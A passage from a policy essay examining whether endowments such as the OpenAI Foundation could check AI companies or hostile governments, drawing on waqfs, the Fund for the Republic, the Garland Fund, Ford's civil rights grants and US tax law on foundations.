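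Those charities could help a company without changing anything they did, because the gift itself pleased the politician. *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), by the same four economists and Brad Hackinen, matched grants from corporate foundations with comments that nonprofits and companies submitted on proposed federal rules between 2003 and 2016. Shortly after a company gave to a nonprofit, that nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. When a company's grantees had commented, regulators' explanations of the final rule were closer to what the company had written.

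This does not prove that the grants changed anyone's mind. A company may fund a group that already agrees with it, just as a rule they both care about comes up. But the regulator still hears from two voices that seem independent and have a financial link that is hard to see. The study also covered companies' own foundations, whose directors are often company executives, so its findings probably apply more to the OpenAI Foundation as it is now than to an endowment with outside trustees and a broad portfolio.

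### AI money and its critics

Technology companies already pay for much of the research that might be used to criticise them. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, examined the funding of AI professors at four leading universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

Google and its former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, had given more than $21 million to New America, a think tank in Washington. In 2017 Barry Lynn, the head of its Open Markets programme, praised a European antitrust fine against Google, and New America soon parted with him and his team. Its president denied that Google was behind the decision. Even if that is true, other think tanks could draw conclusions about what a large donor might dislike.

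A related problem is that some funders of AI safety groups have ties to AI companies. Coefficient Giving, one of the largest, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. In late 2025 OpenAI offered $2 million for research into AI's harms. Critics quoted by The Chronicle of Philanthropy called this "grantwashing", arguing that small grants give researchers a conflict of interest and leave the largest risks unaddressed.

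The Chronicle also reports that OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofits, some of them members of Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 groups that had campaigned over the restructuring. OpenAI sent the subpoenas as part of its defence against Musk, and used them to ask about the groups' funding and internal discussions. Some recipients saw them as intimidation. A company in a court case can have good reasons to ask for documents, but answering a subpoena is expensive for a small charity.

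However, donors with AI wealth have also funded people who oppose AI companies. PICO California, a community organising network in the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, received $450,000 from the OpenAI Foundation. Its director told the Chronicle that the grant had no advocacy restrictions beyond the standard legal ones and that PICO would stay in the coalition. The investor Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and has given money to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence.

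Tallinn is strong evidence that AI donors don't always protect their investments. But he made his first fortune from Skype and decides for himself what to fund, whereas a board with fiduciary duties may be more cautious. The PICO grant is weaker evidence, since PICO mostly wants the Foundation to give more. A large grant to someone suing OpenAI would be a better test. No record exists of the proposals that nonprofits never wrote because they expected a donor to refuse.

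### A campaign that would cut AI values by 30%

Suppose a campaign seeks a law that would make AI companies pay for all the damage their systems cause. If it succeeded, those companies' shares would fall by 30%. The campaign asks three foundations, each with $20 billion and a 5% payout, for a grant that would raise its chance of success by two percentage points.

| AI companies' share of the portfolio | Loss if the law passes | Yearly budget afterwards | Expected loss from making the grant |
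|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $6 billion | $700 million | $120 million |
| One third | $2 billion | $900 million | $40 million |
| 10% | $600 million | $970 million | $12 million |

If the grant is $10 million, the total expected cost is $130 million for the foundation with only AI shares and $22 million for the one with 10% in AI. The first foundation's board could refuse in good faith, reasoning that the other $120 million would do more good if spent on vaccines.

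The middle row matters because an ordinary portfolio may be less diversified than it looks. A fund that tracks the largest American companies now has about a third of its money in firms whose value depends heavily on AI. A foundation that wants to be able to oppose AI companies would have to invest a smaller share of its money in them than a market index fund does.

The economist Brigitte Roth Tran showed in 2019 that a foundation might instead do more good through "mission hedging", which means investing in an industry it opposes so that it has the most money when the industry is doing the most harm. A foundation invested mainly in AI shares would be richest when AI companies were most powerful. If its campaign against the industry succeeded, it would lose money only once the danger had shrunk.

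The argument works best for a board with a single purpose. A board that also funds medical research loses the same $6 billion, but its medical grantees still need the money just as much. The hedge can also fail for unrelated reasons, such as when a competitor overtakes the company. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation, which had most of its wealth in Hewlett-Packard and a related company, lost more than half its assets in the technology crash after 2000 and had to cut grants and staff. A foundation could get some of the benefit more safely by holding shares in many AI companies instead of one.

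Eyes on OpenAI has said it will press the OpenAI Foundation to diversify its endowment. Until recently that was hardly practical, because the endowment is a single stake that is hard to sell, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). OpenAI filed confidentially in June to list its shares. After a listing, the Foundation could sell gradually, as the California foundations did, and American charities pay little or no tax on such gains. Whether the board then chooses to diversify will be much better evidence of its intentions than anything it has done so far.

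### Other possible counterweights

Institutions other than foundations might also stand up to a government or an AI company. Here is how the main ones compare on the same three parts of independence.

| Institution | Where the income comes from | Who chooses its leaders | Who can lawfully close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | One company's shares | Its own board, which mostly overlaps with the company's | A court |
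| Diversified foundation | Many investments | Its own board | A court |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state's savings | The government or parliament | Parliament |
| Member-funded group | Dues and small gifts | Its members, or a board | Its members or a court |
| Court | Taxes | Usually politicians | The legislature, within the constitution |
| University | Fees, public grants, gifts and investments | Trustees or the state | A court or the state |

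Sovereign wealth funds can have more money than any foundation and can vote against a company's directors. But they are a poor check on their own governments and may be reluctant to challenge companies. In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended the ethical rules its fund uses to exclude companies. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies.

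A group funded by dues is independent of both states and companies as long as its members can pay, which automation could make harder. Many such groups already have other income. AARP, for example, earns several times as much from licensing its name, largely to the insurer UnitedHealthcare, as from membership dues.

Courts can order a government or company to stop, which no foundation can do. Their independence is often well protected too. American federal judges, for example, serve for life, and Congress cannot cut their pay. But a court has to wait for somebody to bring a case, and people without money rarely bring large ones. Courts and foundations are therefore mostly complements. A foundation can pay for lawsuits that people could not otherwise afford, but this is useful only where judges are still independent.

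Universities come closest to foundations, and the richest have large endowments and choose their own trustees. They also have laboratories and experts, which a foundation has to hire. But few can cover their costs from investments. Even Harvard, with an endowment of more than $50 billion, covers well under half its yearly costs that way, and it depends on the federal government for much of its research money. University AI researchers also often need computing power that only companies can afford to give them.

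A new endowment would therefore compete mainly with older foundations. Most of the $117 billion that American foundations gave in 2025 came from fortunes made before the AI boom, and many of these foundations have long since cut their ties to the companies that produced those fortunes. The Ford Foundation sold the last of its Ford Motor shares in 1974. Independent philanthropic money is not scarce in the United States today, although it is in most other countries.

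Very little American foundation giving goes to checking AI companies. In October 2025, ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, a programme that aims to give the public more say over the technology. That $100 million a year is less than a thousandth of what American foundations give. Inside Philanthropy reports that the Hewlett Foundation is also adding $100 million to its work on threats from technology. Older foundations could multiply Humanity AI's funding without any new endowment, so a donor who saves for this purpose is betting that the donor's own successors will fund the work when older foundations don't.

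## Have endowed institutions checked powerful states before?

An endowment can give future trustees the means to challenge a government but cannot make them do so. The longest record of how endowed institutions use their wealth comes from the Middle East, where private endowments called waqfs paid for mosques, schools, hospitals and fountains for about a thousand years. The economist Timur Kuran argues that waqfs did almost nothing to restrain rulers.

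### The Islamic waqf

Under classical Islamic law, a Muslim could turn land or buildings into a waqf, whose rent paid for a service forever. The founder described the service in a deed, a caretaker carried out the instructions, and a judge supervised the caretaker. A ruler who confiscated a waqf risked looking impious, so property in a waqf was much safer than privately owned property.

Waqfs became very rich. Kuran's *Institutional Roots of Authoritarian Rule in the Middle East* (2013) cites estimates that they received 27% of tax revenue in Anatolia in the 1530s and held half of Egypt's land in 1517. Yet his *The Political Impotence of Islamic Waqfs* (2023) concludes that they never fostered a political movement or ideology.

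His explanation starts with the deed, which might fix a school's subjects, the number of teachers and their salaries. Founders could allow some changes in advance, such as one exchange of a property for a better one, but once a caretaker had made that exchange, no further exchange was legal. If a later sultan imposed a ruinous tax on the neighbourhood, the caretaker could not spend the school's rents on opposing it.

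A waqf also had to provide its service alone, unless its founder had authorised it to cooperate with others. In Kuran's example, a caretaker whose school keeps losing supplies to thieves could petition officials for protection, but could not form an association of schools to demand better policing. The law also required each founder to be an individual, which Kuran thinks probably reflected rulers' dislike of private coalitions.

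The people who used a waqf had no say in how it worked. They could complain to a judge, but they had to prove that the caretaker had broken the deed, and they had no right to see the accounts. In a sample of 1,544 waqf lawsuits from seventeenth-century Istanbul, only six accused a caretaker of mismanagement or fraud, and current or former waqf officials brought all six. Of the 1,902 caretakers replaced in the town of Sivas between 1700 and 1850, 74% had died in office. Kuran argues that people grew used to accepting services passively and never learned to organise.

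Judges were the last obstacle, because they decided which changes a founder would have wanted. Kuran writes in *Freedoms Delayed* (2023) that they commonly withheld permission until somebody bribed them. People who could solve a problem with a bribe had less reason to form a coalition. The ruler also appointed the judges, so even a waqf with its own income depended on the state for permission to change.

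Kuran contrasts waqfs with the corporations of medieval Europe, which included universities, guilds, religious orders and many cities. A corporation outlived its members, as a waqf outlived its founder, but its living members could rewrite its rules, choose new allies and decide to oppose a king. Cities joined forces against royal taxes, for example. Corporations were not necessarily democratic, and Kuran notes that professors could run a university without consulting the students.

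The legal form probably explains only part of the difference. European kings needed money from their cities, so cities could bargain by refusing to pay, whereas a soup kitchen funded by a waqf had nothing a sultan needed. Like a corporation, a modern foundation can usually change its programmes and work with other funders, but it has little more leverage over a government than a waqf had.

### Doubts about Kuran's explanation

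Alice Evans, in *"Freedoms Delayed" by Timur Kuran (review)*, finds Kuran's account persuasive but suspects it may reverse cause and effect. She notes that Indonesia, the largest Muslim-majority country, is about as democratic as Latin America. Islam reached Indonesia through trade, whereas it spread through the Middle East by conquest, and rulers there later allied with the clergy. Those rulers may have kept waqfs rigid because they were already autocrats. Kuran partly agrees, since he thinks rulers accepted waqfs on terms that would keep them harmless. If so, a better waqf deed would not have helped much, because no ruler would have allowed it.

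The political scientist Ahmet Kuru gives more weight to who paid the scholars. In the Tony Blair Institute's *The Ulema-State Alliance* (2021), he argues that most Islamic scholars kept their distance from rulers between the eighth and eleventh centuries, when they or their families earned their living from commerce. Kuru writes in Jadaliyya that some, such as the jurist Abu Hanifa, refused to take any money from the state. Then Nizam al-Mulk, the chief minister of the Seljuk Empire, founded a chain of colleges funded by politically motivated endowments. The colleges' graduates tended to side with the state. In Kuru's account, these endowments made scholars less independent because a powerful official had provided them.

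The legal scholar Noah Feldman is more positive about the scholars. In a talk on his book *The Fall and Rise of the Islamic State* (2008), he argues that they restrained rulers for more than a thousand years because they, not the ruler, determined what God's law required. A ruler who broke that law risked losing his legitimacy. The balance ended in the nineteenth century, when Ottoman reformers codified the law and scholars lost their special authority to interpret it. *Goodbye to the Despot* (2018) questions Feldman's history on the ground that the Ottoman Empire mixed many traditions besides Islamic law.

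Feldman's talk is relevant to waqfs because, as Kuran notes, religious officials earned substantial income from supervising them. These endowments may therefore have helped fund a check on rulers without taking part in politics themselves.

Other critics think Kuran exaggerates how rigid waqfs were. The historian Roger Owen reviewed Kuran's earlier book on the region's economy in MERIP's *Kuran, The Long Divergence* (2011). He wrote that people used waqfs creatively to get around inheritance rules, and that Kuran neglected the damage Western imperialism did. The Middle East Forum's *Did State Absorption of Religious Endowment Catalyze Political Islam?* holds that waqfs had real autonomy over land and welfare until modern states took them over. But that autonomy would not necessarily have given them the means to oppose a sultan.

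Today's waqfs govern themselves much as corporations do, yet civil society in the Middle East is still weak. In another chapter of *Freedoms Delayed* (2023), Kuran argues that a century is too short to learn civic skills that people had no chance to practise for a millennium, and that autocrats have suppressed civil society. He may be right, but this explanation makes his theory hard to test, because the theory then predicts a weak civil society both before and after the reform.

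It therefore remains uncertain whether waqfs helped to cause autocracy. There is much better evidence that an institution can have great wealth and centuries of relative safety without ever challenging the state.

### The Fund for the Republic

American foundations have had far more freedom than waqfs to choose their causes. In the early 1950s, Senator Joseph McCarthy and others were accusing thousands of Americans of communist sympathies. The Ford Foundation, then the world's richest, used this freedom to create the Fund for the Republic, a separate organisation to defend civil liberties. The Fund began work in December 1952, and Ford gave it $15 million in all, roughly $180 million in today's money.

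The Ford Foundation's trustees gave the Fund for the Republic independence. According to Princeton University Library's *Fund for the Republic Records*, the trustees agreed not to review the fund's work every year, and they could suspend payments only if it lost its tax exemption or departed from its purpose.

The Fund began timidly. Its planners did not want it "tagged as a defender of Communists", and one of its first projects was a study of the communist threat inside the United States. In its first year it turned down 46 grant applications and approved four, which totaled $174,500, or about 1% of its money.

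The Fund became bolder in June 1954 under a new president, Robert Hutchins, who had led the University of Chicago. He proposed studies of blacklisting, housing for minorities and the fears of teachers, and within a year the Fund had committed more than $1.6 million.

*The Fund for the Republic Faces McCarthyism* (Reeves, 1969) describes two of the Fund's studies, which documented how the government's security programmes treated ordinary people. The lawyer Rowland Watts collected cases of drafted soldiers who had received "undesirable" discharges because of what they or their relatives had believed before they joined the Army. In one case the relative was a dead mother-in-law. Adam Yarmolinsky published 50 cases of federal employees, chosen from more than 200 that 123 lawyers had gathered in 12 cities. A postal worker accused of keeping communist art and literature at home owned reproductions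 of Picasso and Renoir and one copy of *Das Kapital*, which had been recommended for a college course.

The Fund also spent $22,000 helping a Senate subcommittee on constitutional rights distribute transcripts of its hearings and analyse its questionnaires. At about the same time, other parts of Congress were investigating the Fund. An endowment that opposes a government may have allies within that government, and a small grant can help them.

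Before the Fund was a year old, Representative Carroll Reece cited it as a reason to investigate foundations again, and his committee pursued the Fund for over two years without proving any wrongdoing. In 1955 Hutchins and his deputy said they would not hesitate to hire former Communists, and within days the tax authorities and two more congressional committees had opened inquiries. *The New York Times* praised the two security studies, but the *Tablet*, a right-wing Brooklyn paper, accused the Fund of sabotaging efforts to expose a conspiracy. Some of the criticism was fair, because a bibliography on communism that the Fund had paid for left out several important anti-communist works.

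Henry Ford II, a Ford Foundation trustee and the founder's grandson, publicly accused Hutchins of poor judgement and encouraged a member of the Fund's board to remove him. The Fund's separate board proved useful when, after a thirteen-hour debate in January 1956, it kept Hutchins. But it also required lawyers to approve each proposal before the board could consider it, and every grant then needed the board's unanimous consent. Although the Fund had been created to defend constitutional rights, the board banned the hiring of current or former Communists and of anyone who had invoked the Fifth Amendment right not to testify against oneself.

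Hutchins was losing interest in making grants. By 1959 he had persuaded the board to put the remaining money into a centre in California where scholars would discuss the principles of a free society. The centre depended heavily on his reputation, and the University of California absorbed it in 1979, two years after his death.

The Fund came too late to do much about McCarthy. The Senate censured him in December 1954, and the studies by Watts and Yarmolinsky appeared the following year. But the security programmes outlasted him, and the Fund gave the public evidence about them. Watts had recommended that the Army judge soldiers only on their service. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that the law already required this. The ruling ended the practice that the Fund had paid Watts to expose, though former soldiers had brought the case and there is no evidence that the study decided it.

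### A cheaper programme at Rockefeller

Earlier, between 1944 and 1952, the Rockefeller Foundation gave Cornell University $167,500 for studies of civil liberties led by the political scientist Robert Cushman. This was about a ninetieth of what Ford gave the Fund. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the foundation turned down Cushman's first request in 1942 but agreed two years later, after he proposed scholarly studies that would be more objective than the work of "crusading organizations".

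Most of the money came in 1948, for research on government loyalty programmes. Cushman thought the best way to expose the dangers of the House Committee on Un-American Activities was to record the facts "accurately and dispassionately". His team published a book on the committee in 1952, while McCarthy was still powerful.

The series also drew attacks. Representative Eugene Cox cited it in 1951 when he called for an investigation of foundations. Walter Gellhorn, a law professor who wrote for the series, asked Joseph Willits, who ran the foundation's social science programme, whether his involvement was embarrassing. Willits told him that only poor or dishonest work would embarrass the foundation. Gellhorn's book on secrecy and loyalty tests in science later won an award.

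The Rockefeller programme had some advantages over the Fund. University scholarship attracted less hostility than a new organisation with $15 million and an outspoken president, and Willits had the confidence to defend the programme. But it also required less of its backers, because the foundation paid for books about people who had lost their jobs and did not pay for lawyers to represent them.

Both programmes assumed that officials and voters would respond to well-documented facts. HistPhil's *Radical Fund Book Forum* (2026) casts doubt on whether they still do in the United States. It finds that research has recently had little effect on policymakers and judges with firm ideological views, and that the people now running the federal government are openly hostile to mainstream philanthropy.

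### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

Foundations can also pay people to fight their own cases. The best-known American example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, in which the Supreme Court ruled racially segregated public schools unconstitutional in 1954. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and its legal arm won the case after a campaign of more than twenty years that began with money from the American Fund for Public Service.

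The Garland Fund takes its common name from Charles Garland, who at first refused a million-dollar inheritance because he disapproved of the system that had produced it. He gave the money to the new fund in 1922 and asked its directors to distribute it "as fast as it can be put into reliable hands". The fund therefore had an endowment but was never a perpetual foundation. Garland also told the directors not to use grants to control anyone's policy.

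In *The Price of Civil Rights*, Megan Ming Francis (2019) argues that private funders used their money to shape the agenda of a group that badly needed it. She calls this "movement capture".

In the 1920s the NAACP's priority was to stop lynching and mob violence. It got an anti-lynching bill through the House of Representatives, though not the Senate, and in 1923 it won *Moore v. Dempsey*, in which the Supreme Court held that a trial dominated by a mob was not fair. Francis read the minutes of the NAACP's board meetings from 1911 to 1940 and coded the subjects they covered. Racial violence came up more than labour, education or voting in every year until 1931, after which education became much more prominent.

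She traces the change to the Garland Fund. In May 1929 its board stopped accepting applications and began designing its own projects. Its first plan for a large civil rights campaign would have cost about $300,000, of which only $10,000 was for work against lynching. Morris Ernst, the fund's treasurer, then pressed Walter White of the NAACP for a cheaper version. White complained that he did not know what Ernst wanted, and eventually sent a draft "along the lines which you suggested", adding that he had "no pride of authorship". The final plan offered $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, railway cars, juries and housing. The board approved it six to five.

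White had little choice. Before the Garland Fund's first grant in 1922, the NAACP had never received a foundation grant or a gift of $1,000 or more. James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader and the only Black member of the Garland Fund's board, had advised the fund in 1924 to prioritize the fight against lynching.

John Fabian Witt, who has written a history of the Garland Fund, disagrees with Francis. He once suggested that the NAACP had captured the fund, but in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)* (2025) he describes "mutual remaking", in which Black organisations learned from union organisers and the unions learned how much racism weakened them. He also stresses that the board was divided. Its Communist members and their allies opposed the NAACP grant because they preferred other groups, so the narrow vote was partly a fight among radicals over who should lead the movement.

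The letters that Francis quotes are good evidence that Ernst pushed the NAACP towards lawsuits it had not asked for, but they do not prove that the NAACP would otherwise have kept its old priorities. By the Tuskegee Institute's count, the number of lynching victims fell from 57 in 1922 to 10 in 1929, although it rose to 21 in 1930. The NAACP still had reason to fight mob violence, but it might have widened its work without pressure from a donor.

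### Did the lawsuits need a patient funder?

Many scholars of civil rights law think test cases need outside money because they take years and rarely pay for themselves. Francis agrees in the case of *Brown*, which she says would never have happened without the Garland Fund. An early part of the Fund's grant paid the lawyer Nathan Margold to plan the campaign. Goluboff (2025), in *Putting labor, civil rights, and civil liberties at the center*, cites the historian Mark Tushnet's finding that Margold's report played a key role in the NAACP's legal strategy.

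But the Garland Fund's investments collapsed in the Depression, and in 1931 it told the NAACP that it could not meet its pledge. By 1934 Charles Hamilton Houston, the NAACP's new chief lawyer, had a budget of $10,000, a tenth of the original promise. He concluded that this was too little for two national campaigns and concentrated on schools. The Fund's losses further narrowed an agenda that its directors' preferences had already limited.

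The Garland Fund closed in 1941, thirteen years before *Brown*, so others had to pay for most of the litigation. The fund's history is good evidence that a small early grant can start something important. It is much weaker evidence for a permanent endowment, though a better diversified one might have kept its promise.

Winning in court was not enough either. Ten years after *Brown*, only about 1% of Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. Integration sped up after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which let the federal government withhold money from segregated schools. Mass protest had done much to get that law passed. In *What Money Can Do*, Dudziak (2025) hopes that today's rich will not use the Garland Fund as a template, and thinks the wider civil rights movement shows the importance of mass mobilisation.

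### The Ford Foundation's choice of moderates

Ford itself took longer to support civil rights groups on a large scale. Its staff had understood race to be a forbidden subject, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's history of the grants. It had paid for research on segregated schools through another fund, but gave the NAACP only a little money directly. In 1965 Christopher Edley, its first Black programme officer, argued that it should do more. Work relating to African Americans then grew from 2.5% of its domestic grant spending to 40% by 1970.

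The National Urban League, which worked on jobs, housing and training and was one of the more moderate civil rights groups, received by far the largest share of any of them. The NAACP's legal arm received more than $2 million in two grants. Edley had visited the groups leading the protests, including Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, and judged that none could provide steady leadership for the movement. He wanted to "reduce the dominant role of the man in the street". King's organisation received one programme grant, for training ministers. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, a more radical group, never received anything.

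Critics see this as another case of capture. The historian Karen Ferguson argues that the liberal establishment, including Ford, wanted to domesticate Black Power, the movement for Black political and economic self-determination. The sociologist Herbert Haines found that militant protest increased donations to civil rights groups overall, especially to moderate ones. If he is right, the protesters whom Ford would not fund helped raise money for the groups it preferred. Ford also followed events more than it led them, because its large grants began after the Civil Rights Act passed.

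Even the Ford Foundation's cautious programme caused an uproar. In 1967 Ford gave $475,000 to the Cleveland branch of the Congress of Racial Equality, partly to register voters in Black neighbourhoods. A few months later Carl Stokes won the mayoral election and became the first Black mayor of a major American city. Opponents accused Ford of swaying the result, and in 1969 Congress questioned its president, McGeorge Bundy, about the grant during the hearings that led to new restrictions on foundations.

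Ford then put more of its money into litigation. By 1976 it had spent nearly $31 million on public interest law and had helped to start or strengthen groups such as the Mexican American Legal Defense and Education Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council. According to an internal report that year, a dollar spent on lawsuits "tends to buy more" than a dollar spent on community development, because one test case can affect many people. Ford's effort to steer protesters towards "constructive action" achieved much less, but many of the legal groups it supported still sue the government today.

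The legal scholar David Pozen argues that changes in tax law since 1969 have pushed foundations towards litigation. Witt is unconvinced, reasoning that if a movement needs both lawsuits and protests, making lawsuits cheaper frees money for both. That may hold for a movement that controls its own budget, but a foundation can fund the lawsuits and not the protests.

### When endowments acted as checks

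In the American cases, the people in charge could decide to take on a new opponent, whereas a waqf's caretaker had almost no such freedom. But a free board can also retreat, as the Fund for the Republic's did when it turned from the loyalty programmes to discussing the principles of freedom. Much depended on individuals. Willits defended his authors, Hutchins took risks that his predecessor had not, and one more hostile vote would have stopped the Garland Fund's grant. A donor can give a board freedom but has little control over who will use it in fifty years.

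The money also had the most effect when another institution could act on the results. The Supreme Court could order the Army to change its discharges and order states to end segregation. A Senate subcommittee could hold hearings, and newspapers could report what the studies found.

Grantees also fared better if they had support of their own. The NAACP raised most of its money from members, so it survived the collapse of the Garland Fund's pledge. The centre in California had no such base and did not last long without Hutchins.

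These cases are too few to show how often endowed institutions check powerful states, and they are well known partly because they produced results. Far more foundation money went to other purposes. In December 1955, while the Fund for the Republic was under attack, the Ford Foundation announced about $500 million in grants for private colleges, hospitals and medical schools, 33 times what it had given the Fund.

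The American cases also come from an economy that needed people's work. The Garland Fund supported a magazine run by A. Philip Randolph, who led a union of Black railway porters. In 1941 Randolph threatened to bring tens of thousands of marchers to Washington unless the government opened defence jobs to Black workers. President Franklin Roosevelt, who needed the factories running smoothly, banned discrimination in the defence industry. After full automation, a government might not need to make such a concession, and the same grant would achieve less. The waqf may be a closer comparison in this respect, since the people it served could not influence the institutions that helped them, and their rulers did not need their consent.

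But endowments after the AI transition could be much larger than any of these American funds. If the OpenAI Foundation spent 5% of its end-2025 holdings each year, and spent $1 on work of this kind for every $33 it spent on everything else, this work would get about $245 million a year. That is more than the whole Fund for the Republic was worth in today's money, and almost two and a half times Humanity AI's yearly budget.

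## Can an endowment survive a hostile government?

A foundation that spent $245 million a year on challenging powerful institutions would make enemies, and a hostile government has several ways to end or tame an endowment. How easily it can use each one depends on who else has to agree. In the United States, the main methods compare like this:

| Method | What the foundation loses | Whose agreement the government needs |
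|---|---|---|
| Seizure | Its assets | Congress, and courts willing to set aside property rights |
| Targeted tax | Part of its income every year | Congress |
| Loss of tax exemption | Untaxed returns and its donors' deductions | The tax authority, unless a court overrules it |
| Criminal investigation | Staff time, legal fees and sometimes its bank accounts | Prosecutors, then a grand jury to indict and a jury to convict |
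| Rules on purpose or lifespan | Its choice of causes, or its future | Congress |

### Monasteries, waqfs and German bonds

Henry VIII closed England's monasteries mostly by legal means. In 1535 his commissioners valued the property of the whole English church. The next year Parliament dissolved the religious houses with incomes below £200 a year, and the larger ones surrendered one by one until 1540. The roughly 800 houses had a combined income that was probably larger than the Crown's ordinary revenue. Henry had sold or given away most of the land by the time he died in 1547. His daughter Mary restored Catholicism in the 1550s, but she could refound only a handful of monasteries because the new owners insisted on keeping the land.

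The Ottoman and Egyptian governments absorbed waqfs more slowly. In 1826 Sultan Mahmud II created a ministry that gradually took over the management and income of the great waqfs. In 1924 the Turkish republic replaced the ministry with a government directorate, which still runs tens of thousands of waqfs. In Egypt, the officers who took power in 1952 abolished waqfs that benefited the founder's family. A 1953 law let a ministry redirect the income of charitable waqfs to causes their founders had not chosen, and in 1957 the government began transferring their farmland to its land reform agency. Many of the mosques and schools stayed open, but the state now paid for them and could decide what they taught.

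German foundations lost their money in the 1920s although nobody was trying to take it. Law and custom had steered their trustees towards government bonds and mortgages, which seemed the safest investments. A dollar cost 4.2 marks in 1914 and 4.2 trillion in November 1923. By then, a million marks in bonds, worth about $240,000 before the war, was worth less than a millionth of a dollar. A 1925 law restored mortgages to a quarter of their original value in gold, but gave most holders of government bonds much less. Foundations that owned land or companies did far better.

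### The Tax Reform Act of 1969

The American law that did most to restrict foundations let them keep their endowments. Wright Patman, a Texas congressman, began investigating foundations in 1961 and found donors who used them to avoid tax, keep control of family companies and borrow on easy terms. A 1965 Treasury report confirmed some of these abuses.

Political grants made the issue urgent. Besides the voter registration grant in Cleveland, the Ford Foundation had given $131,000 to eight former aides of Robert Kennedy after his assassination and supported an experiment in local control of New York schools that ended in a bitter teachers' strike. Representative John Rooney complained that a rival had used a family foundation to win over voters in his Brooklyn district. Members of both parties could imagine a rich opponent doing the same.

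The Act imposed a tax of 10%, now 20%, on money that a private foundation spent on lobbying or on influencing elections. A foundation that did not correct the violation owed a further tax equal to the whole amount. Foundations could still fund voter registration, but only through groups that worked in at least five states and in more than one election. Ford could therefore no longer pay for a registration drive in a single city. Foundations remained free to fund lawsuits and nonpartisan research.

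It also created the payout rule, which at first required a foundation to distribute all its net income or a set percentage of its assets, whichever was greater. When inflation was high, this could erode the endowment. A foundation that earned 10% interest while prices rose by 8% had to give away the full 10%, so its endowment lost about 8% in real value that year. Congress set the percentage at 5% in 1976 and dropped the income test in 1981.

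Senator Albert Gore Sr. of Tennessee wanted to go further and limit how long foundations could last. The Senate Finance Committee approved a version of this limit that would have ended a foundation's tax exemption after 40 years, but the full Senate removed it by a vote of 69 to 18. If the 40 years had started in 1970, the Ford and Rockefeller foundations would have lost their exemptions around 2010.

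One little-used section of the Act could still destroy an endowment. If a private foundation wilfully breaks the rules, either repeatedly or in one flagrant case, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can terminate its status and demand repayment, with interest, of every tax benefit the foundation and its main donors have ever received. The bill can equal the foundation's entire net assets. The IRS may cancel the bill if the money goes to public charities, but the foundation would still cease to exist.

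### The American government and foundations in 2025 and 2026

On 25 September 2025, two weeks after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Donald Trump signed the White House memorandum *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025). It cites Kirk's death, the killing of a healthcare executive, two attempts on Trump's life and a rise of more than 1,000% in attacks on immigration officers. It argues that this violence "does not emerge organically" but comes from organised campaigns, and that investigators therefore have to find out who pays for them.

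The memorandum directs FBI-led task forces to investigate "institutional and individual funders" who aid political violence. It also orders the head of the IRS to ensure that no tax-exempt organisation finances such violence, even indirectly. Paying for violence is already a crime, but the memorandum also lists opinions it describes as common among the perpetrators, including anti-capitalism and "extremism on migration, race, and gender". A foundation that funds lawful work on migration has reason to worry about how investigators will use that list.

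The most prominent target has been the Open Society Foundations, the investor George Soros's network. *Philanthropy in the Crosshairs* (Callahan, 2025) reports that Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche directed federal prosecutors in September 2025 to investigate it for a range of possible crimes. Open Society replied that it condemned terrorism and did not fund it (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Progressive Nonprofits Condemn Trump’s Targeting of George Soros and His Foundations*, 2025). In November, its president told the news site Devex that it had received an inquiry from Congress but none from the Justice Department or the IRS (Mersie, 2025). A year later, no public charges against Open Society had followed.

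The Justice Department has indicted the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group with an endowment of several hundred million dollars. Prosecutors allege that it defrauded donors by secretly paying informants, which the group denies. A judge has refused to dismiss the case.

Congress's July 2025 budget law raised the tax on the investment income of the richest private universities from 1.4% to as much as 8%, starting in 2026. House Republicans had argued that these universities behaved like large corporations and should be taxed more like them. Harvard expected the change to cost it about $300 million a year. The House also voted to raise the tax on the investment income of foundations with at least $5 billion in assets from 1.39% to 10%, but the Senate dropped that part.

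A 10% tax on investment income can erode an endowment over decades. Suppose a foundation earns 7.5% a year before inflation and spends as much as it can without losing real value. If the tax rate rises from 1.39% to 10% and the foundation doesn't cut its grants, the endowment loses about 0.65% of its real value each year, or more than a quarter in fifty years. The House's tax would not have applied to the OpenAI Foundation, because it is a public charity.

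In August 2026 the New York Post reported that aides to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were preparing a "blueprint" for revoking the tax exemptions of Open Society, the Southern Poverty Law Center and other left-leaning groups. Officials reportedly wanted to finish much of the work before the November midterms. Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Raphael Warnock demanded to see the plan in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026) on 2 September. They noted that federal law bars senior political officials from requesting an audit of a particular taxpayer, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. They also cited testimony by the IRS's chief executive that Trump's criticisms of his opponents had "no influence" on the agency.

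Walter Olson, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *An Ideologically Driven Plan To Target Nonprofits?* (2026), calls the plan's legal basis unclear. Revocation normally requires a detailed audit, formal notice and a chance to go to court, so the government would have struggled to finish it in ten weeks.

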